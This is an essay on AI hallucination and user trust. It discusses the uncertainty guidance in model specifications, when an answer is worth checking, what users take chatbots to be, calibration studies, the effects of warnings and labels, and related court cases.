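OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave when unsure. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one. It also ranks a hedged answer slightly below a confident one if the answer is right, and slightly above it if the answer is wrong. Under the spec, the model should mention its uncertainty when this could affect what the user does, and take particular care when the stakes are high.

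Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated, admitting when it is uncertain or doesn't know and sounding no more or less confident than it is. This applies even where good evidence conflicts with the position of an official body.

Neither document sets a confidence threshold for answering. OpenAI's ranking places not answering above answering wrongly, but it doesn't specify how many right answers a model should give up to avoid one wrong one. Anthropic's standard doesn't require that tradeoff, since a model can state 30% confidence and still offer an answer. That could work well in conversation, provided the stated confidence is accurate and the user reads it.

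The rules also work only as well as the training that implements them. Claude Fable 5.1 didn't get 32% of AA-Omniscience questions right. It answered about two-thirds of those wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. The published scores don't show how many of the wrong answers came with a warning. Even so, users can't assume that Claude will decline to answer whenever it doesn't know.

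### When an answer is worth checking

Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of checking. If a check catches every error, it is worth making when

e × L > c, or equivalently e > c/L

Suppose a lawyer asks a model, without search, for a case that supports her argument. Looking up the case takes three minutes, which costs $15 at $300 an hour. Assume that citing an invented case costs $5,000, the fine in *Mata v. Avianca*, ignoring the harm to her client and her reputation. She should then look up the case unless the chance that it is invented is below 15/5,000, or 0.3%.

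No current model comes close to that. Of the questions Gemini 4 Carbon answered either rightly or wrongly, it got about 7% wrong. Skipping a $15 check therefore has an expected loss of around $360. If a document has ten citations and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.927<sup>10</sup>, or about 53%. The true error rate for case citations could be higher or lower than 7%, but checking would still be worthwhile unless the rate were more than 20 times lower.

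Suppose two friends disagree about the capital of Mongolia and ask the model to settle it, with the loser buying a $5 drink. The model is wrong on such questions perhaps once in a hundred times, so trusting it costs five cents on average. If a minute of their time is worth 50 cents, a one-minute check isn't worth it.

A model can be worth using even when the user has to check everything. Suppose the lawyer would need 20 minutes to find a suitable case herself. Asking the model takes one minute and checking its answer takes three, and if the case turns out to be invented, she has to spend the 20 minutes anyway. Her average time is 4 + 20e minutes, where e is the model's error rate. With an error rate of 24%, like Fable's when it gives a full answer, that is about nine minutes, and the model saves time as long as its error rate is below 80%.

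If checking took 18 minutes instead of three, the average would be 19 + 20e minutes, and the model would save time only if it was wrong less than 5% of the time. So for a careful user, checking time can matter more than the model's accuracy. This is why Willison calls invented code the least dangerous kind of hallucination. If a model uses a function that doesn't exist, the program usually fails as soon as someone runs it.

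### Which uses the evidence supports

LLMs are most reliable when they transform text that the user supplies, for example by translating it, shortening it or turning it into a table, because the facts are in the input and the user can compare the two versions. The GDP.pdf results are a reason for caution with long documents that have many requirements. A user who has already read the document is safest, because she can notice both additions and omissions. Someone who uses a summary to avoid reading a contract can't check for these errors, so she saves time at the risk of relying on a wrong or incomplete summary.

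Drafting is also a good use, because the user wants plausible language. Someone applying for a job, for example, wants a cover letter that sounds like one, and she already knows her own history. Even a model's inventions can be useful, because they can show a designer what looks natural. The programmer Steve Yegge designed a tool for AI agents, watched which nonexistent commands they tried, and added those commands until nearly every guess was correct. SoundSlice, a music service, built a feature because ChatGPT kept telling people that it already existed. The danger in a draft comes from details the user didn't supply, such as figures, quotations and references, and Deloitte's mistakes were of this kind.

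For important factual questions, a system that searches and links to its sources is a better choice than a model on its own, mainly because its answers are easier to check. The user should open the page, find the claim and consider whether the page is trustworthy. A neutral question such as "Does this therapy work?" is also more likely to get a balanced answer than one that assumes the therapy works.

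A model's unaided recall is good enough for common facts when a mistake would do little harm. The main exceptions are facts that have changed since training, such as who is pope, and popular myths, which many people have written down as true. A model can present either as common knowledge, and asking the question again may not expose the error.

The evidence doesn't support relying on a model's unaided recall for rare facts, exact quotations or citations. A model may get them right, and the best models now decline many questions they can't answer, but even a small error rate is too high when a mistake would be serious and a search takes three minutes. A name or a case that a model produces from memory can still be a useful lead if the user looks it up before using it.

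## What users take the systems to be

Users who check only some of a chatbot's answers have to judge which ones are likely to be wrong. Those who think it looks answers up may judge differently from those who think it predicts text. Hicks and colleagues, who call ChatGPT's output bullshit, argue that people decide how to treat these systems partly from "the often metaphorical way in which their abilities and function are communicated" (quoted in PsyPost). There is good evidence that how people describe AI is correlated with how much they trust it, but much less evidence that giving them a better description makes them check more.

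### Talking search engines

Lin cites a 2025 study by Brachman and colleagues to support his claim that users confuse generation with search. According to a summary in *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), 24 people at a large technology company used a chatbot to find information and described how they thought it worked. Seventeen talked about search, while only nine mentioned concepts such as large language models.

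These numbers support Lin's claim less strongly than they appear to. The chatbot in the study did consult sources, so people who said it searched were right about part of what it did. They would have been mistaken only if they also assumed that everything in the answer came from the search, and the counts don't show how many assumed that.

More worryingly, many participants judged the answers by simple cues such as length instead of the credibility of the sources, and they were highly confident in wrong answers. Sixteen of the 24 wanted to know more about the system's reasoning, but only 11 of those 16 opened the details the chatbot provided.

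Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, interviewed 16 regular chatbot users while they carried out search tasks. Most understood the system too abstractly to explain why it had given a particular answer, and many had ideas about it that were wrong, incomplete or both. Some thought of the chatbot's source of information as both a loose mass of text and a structured database. The participants came from the researchers' own network, and most were designers or computer scientists. They rated their technical knowledge at about 8 out of 10 on average, so the general public probably knows less.

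Although these users had a vague idea of the system, they didn't trust it blindly. They worried about its limits, including some it didn't have, and made up for them by combining the chatbot with ordinary web searches. Eleven of the 16 still used search engines more often than chat.

Degachi and colleagues also tested whether the interface could teach people how the system worked. They built four versions of a chatbot that searched the web. The first showed only the answer, and the others successively added a list of sources, the search query the system had written, and a line stating whether the answer was in the source documents. The additions made the system easier to interpret only for people who already had a fairly complete picture of it, and they lowered satisfaction. A developer who wants satisfied users therefore has some reason to leave them out.

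Lin also cites research in which users misunderstood what a product's different kinds of memory store and reuse. This misunderstanding can affect how much they trust an answer. A user who thinks correcting a chatbot teaches it may rely on it for the same fact a week later, although her correction didn't change the model's weights.

Besides educating users, developers may be able to change the systems to fit what users expect. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) found that people had conflicting ideas about how information-seeking dialogue systems work, and that the accuracy of these ideas affected how well they did. It also found that a system could do better by adapting to its users' expectations, even without telling them. If people treat a chatbot as a search engine, for example, its developers could make it search whenever they ask for a fact. Users' idea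 of how it works would then be more accurate, though they would still need to know that its answers can depart from the sources.

### What Americans compare AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of such descriptions. It is apparently an earlier version of the survey that Lin cites on public metaphors. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to give the best metaphor for how AI works and explain their choice. They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months. After removing answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors, most of which they sorted into 20 groups. The table shows some of these groups.

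| Metaphor for AI | Share of answers | Change over the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Less common |
| Assistant | 8% | More common |
| Computer | 7% | Less common |
| Mirror or echo | 4% | Less common |
| Teacher | 3% | More common |
| Friend | 2% | More common |

Another 5% compared AI to a library or an encyclopaedia. Together with those who compared it to a search engine, about 14% described something like a source of facts. The comparison to a brain is closer to the idea of a reasoning engine. None of the 20 groups corresponds to autocomplete or a parrot. The nearest is the mirror, though at least one person described a computer that predicts the next word and understands nothing. Most Americans evidently did not think of AI as a producer of plausible language, the view that has dominated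 much of the academic argument.

Some answers combined several views. One person compared AI to what would happen "if google pretended to be a human" and gave the top answers instead of links, which is roughly what a chatbot with search does.

The survey was about AI in general, so some people may have had robots or image generators in mind. Respondents were also asked for their way of thinking about AI, not an accurate account of it. People who called AI a genie or a library therefore didn't necessarily mean it literally, and those who chose "library" may know that AI makes things up.

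### Metaphors and trust

Cheng and colleagues then used language models to score each metaphor for how human, warm and competent it made AI seem. For humanness, they compared the probability of "he" or "she" as the subject of the metaphor with that of "it":

A = log([P(he) + P(she)] / P(it))

They counted a metaphor as human-like if A was above zero. "AI is a teacher" qualifies, because "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". To measure warmth and competence, they checked whether the wording was closer in meaning to a list of warm or competent words than to a list of their opposites.

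Over the survey, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average perceived warmth rose by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%. So people were coming to see AI as friendlier but not more capable, while the models were improving quickly.

The scoring is unreliable for single answers. For example, it rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm. Such mistakes may mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, so the trends deserve more confidence than any individual score.

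Cheng and colleagues tested whether the metaphors helped predict people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it in future. The date and people's age, sex, race and frequency of AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised these figures to 21% and 18%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less.

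Cheng and colleagues call this strong prediction, which overstates the result, since about four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained. It is also unclear whether people trust AI because they think of it as a brain or choose a flattering comparison because they already trust it. Experiments on other subjects show that a metaphor can affect opinions. In research that Cheng and colleagues cite, describing crime as a virus instead of a beast made people favour rehabilitation over punishment. But choosing a policy on crime is very different from deciding whether to look up a date, and people's general trust in AI may have little to do with whether they check a particular answer.

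### The confidence gap

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people an LLM's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to participants.

In the experiments, 301 Americans each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. The participants mostly lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and the researchers told them not to look anything up for the trivia questions.

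One measure was the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It sorts the answers into groups B<sub>m</sub> by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (|B<sub>m</sub>|/N) × |conf(B<sub>m</sub>) − acc(B<sub>m</sub>)|

where N is the total number of answers, |B<sub>m</sub>| is the number in the group, and conf and acc are the group's average confidence and share of right answers. Suppose people give 60 answers an average confidence of 90%, but only 55% of these are right, and give another 40 answers 60%, of which half are right. The error is then 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.25. For all three models, this error was much larger for the participants than for the model. On the multiple-choice questions, the main reason was that people thought the answers were more accurate than they were.

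That result may depend partly on the choice of questions, because people used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate it on a set where it is wrong about half the time. The table gives a more informative measure, the chance that a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People reading its explanations |
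|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities thus held a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached users, who had almost no idea which answers to check. These models are old, and newer ones may express uncertainty better.

### Length and wording

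In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34.

The wording strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest when the model wrote that it was not sure and highest when it wrote that it was sure, whichever model had written the answer. Readers were also more confident in longer explanations, which agrees with Brachman's finding that people used length as a sign of quality. But longer explanations did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on that test with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

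Steyvers and colleagues then looked at what would happen if the wording matched the model's real confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed, for example where a model with low confidence had written that it was not sure. People's estimates were then closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging for OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules asking their models to express uncertainty, because it suggests that readers would take notice.

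However, people's answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much without a way to find a better one. Outside the experiment, users could search for the answer, so honest wording might be more valuable in ordinary use.

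Uncertain wording is useful only if it depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, and asking a model to sound unsure does not ensure this. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity afterwards. When told to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The instruction produced a plausible reason to doubt a correct answer, and a reader who believed it would have understood the physics less well than before.

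### Conversation and warmth

McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Their explanation is that a chatbot that converses well weakens what they call the negative machine heuristic, people's tendency to think that machines lack human intuition. Access to a verification tool could restore some scepticism.

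A friendly manner and factual accuracy come from different parts of a model's training, so there is no reason to expect a chattier model to be more accurate. But people are used to judging other people, whose fluent, attentive replies often show that they have understood the question. The same cue is misleading when a model can write an attentive reply on a subject it has learned nothing about.

Giving people a way to check a chatbot's claims doesn't guarantee that they will benefit from it. In another experiment, people could check the claims but still relied on the chatbot too much. A warm style increased this reliance indirectly, by making people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. People who consulted other AI systems tended to do better, while those who used an ordinary web search did not. However, people may have searched the web mainly for the questions they found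 hardest, so this result doesn't show that web searches are useless.

Human-like wording doesn't always make people more gullible. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that people taking a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help were less susceptible to its errors when it was polite. Perhaps a polite chatbot seems less authoritative, so people feel freer to disagree with it. Lin cites research in which human-like cues changed people's judgements of accuracy and risk, but "human-like" covers politeness, warmth, chattiness and the use of "I", which may not all have the same effect.

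The interface in which people read a text may affect its credibility less than one would expect. When researchers presented text in different interfaces, including one modelled on Wikipedia, people found it about equally credible in each. They also rated text from an LLM as no less competent or trustworthy than text by a person, and found it clearer and more engaging. The participants mostly responded to the text itself, even though an encyclopaedia has editors and a chatbot doesn't.

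### Warnings and labels

The most direct way to change what people take a system to be is to tell them about its limits. In an online experiment with 419 people, showing some participants a warning about hallucinations before they rated LLM text lowered the perceived accuracy of text with minor or major hallucinations, but had no significant effect on ratings of genuine text. This is what a warning should do, since the aim is to make people doubt hallucinations without making them distrust accurate text.

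In a preregistered experiment, 508 people read a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and some saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's training data were uncertain. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how much they trusted the chatbot or believed the information, and their existing attitudes mattered much more.

The two results may be compatible. If the information about sunscreen was accurate, both experiments found that a warning did little to change people's belief in accurate text. The warnings also differed. A reader told "This system can invent things" knows what to look for, whereas a reader told about training data has to work out what that implies for the answer in front of her. People may also be able to use a warning only against errors they could notice anyway. A warning may lead someone to reread a paragraph and spot an absurd claim, but rereading won't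 show her that a birthday is wrong.

A label can also make people reject good answers. A second experiment in the same sunscreen research, with 1,059 people, presented either a scientist or a chatbot as the source. People trusted the scientist more and found the information more credible when it was attributed to the scientist. That is sensible if they know nothing else about the source, but it is a mistake to rate the same correct information lower because it came from a chatbot. Labeling the chatbot a bullshit generator would presumably lower the rating further.

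Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 93 are right. If a dismissive label makes a user reject one answer in five, regardless of which are right, she avoids about 1.4 wrong answers and loses about 18.6 right ones. This leaves her worse off unless a wrong answer harms her more than 13 times as much as a right one helps her. If she checks those 20 answers instead, she loses only the time it takes.

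A general warning also doesn't help a reader tell which answers are wrong if it lowers her confidence in every answer by the same amount, because she still ranks the answers in the same order. It can correct only her overall level of trust, and the right correction depends on how accurate the model is. If readers are 80% confident in a model that is right 55% of the time, a warning that lowers their confidence by 25 points makes it accurate on average. If the model is right 93% of the time, the same warning would leave their confidence 38 points too low. A fixed warning therefore becomes less appropriate as models improve, unlike wording that varies with the model's confidence in each answer.

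Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* that researchers often confuse scepticism, verification and reliance. A person may suspect that an answer is wrong, not check it, and act on it anyway. Most of the experiments on warnings and sources used ratings, which come closest to measuring scepticism. These ratings may not predict behaviour. Participants in the sunscreen experiment trusted the scientist more, but other research suggests that people follow advice from AI as readily as advice from humans.

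The evidence doesn't show that replacing "it looks things up" with "it predicts text" would make people check more. Researchers could test this by giving several groups the same chatbot, describing it differently to each, and counting how often people check its right and wrong answers. A good description would increase checking mainly of the wrong answers. "It predicts text" might not do this, since it applies equally to every answer. "It is often wrong about obscure people and exact citations" at least tells people which answers need checking.

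### What a reasonable reader believes

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court held that a reasonable reader wouldn't take ChatGPT's false claim of embezzlement as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings. Experiments give this reasoning mixed support. A warning about hallucinations lowered belief in false text, but a disclaimer about training data had no detectable effect. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers to difficult questions.

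The ruling can still be right, because the legal test is what a reasonable reader would believe in the circumstances, which may differ from what the average participant in an experiment believes. A person who has read several warnings and still repeats an accusation without checking it may be typical but not reasonable.

A warning about all of a chatbot's output is hard to apply in a defamation case, which concerns one sentence. A reader who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes has a reason to doubt its claim that a man embezzled money, but she cannot tell from the warning whether that claim is invented. It would also be unreasonable for her to disbelieve everything ChatGPT writes, since much of it is true. Even if she only becomes less sure that the man is honest, the false claim may have harmed him.

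The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* considered a different situation, in which a chatbot answered for an airline about the airline's own business. A customer has good reason to expect a company to know its own rules, whatever technology it uses to explain them. How people reasonably interpret an answer depends on who offers it and for what purpose, as well as on how the model produces it. A reader could reasonably believe an answer on the airline's website but check one that the same model gave elsewhere.
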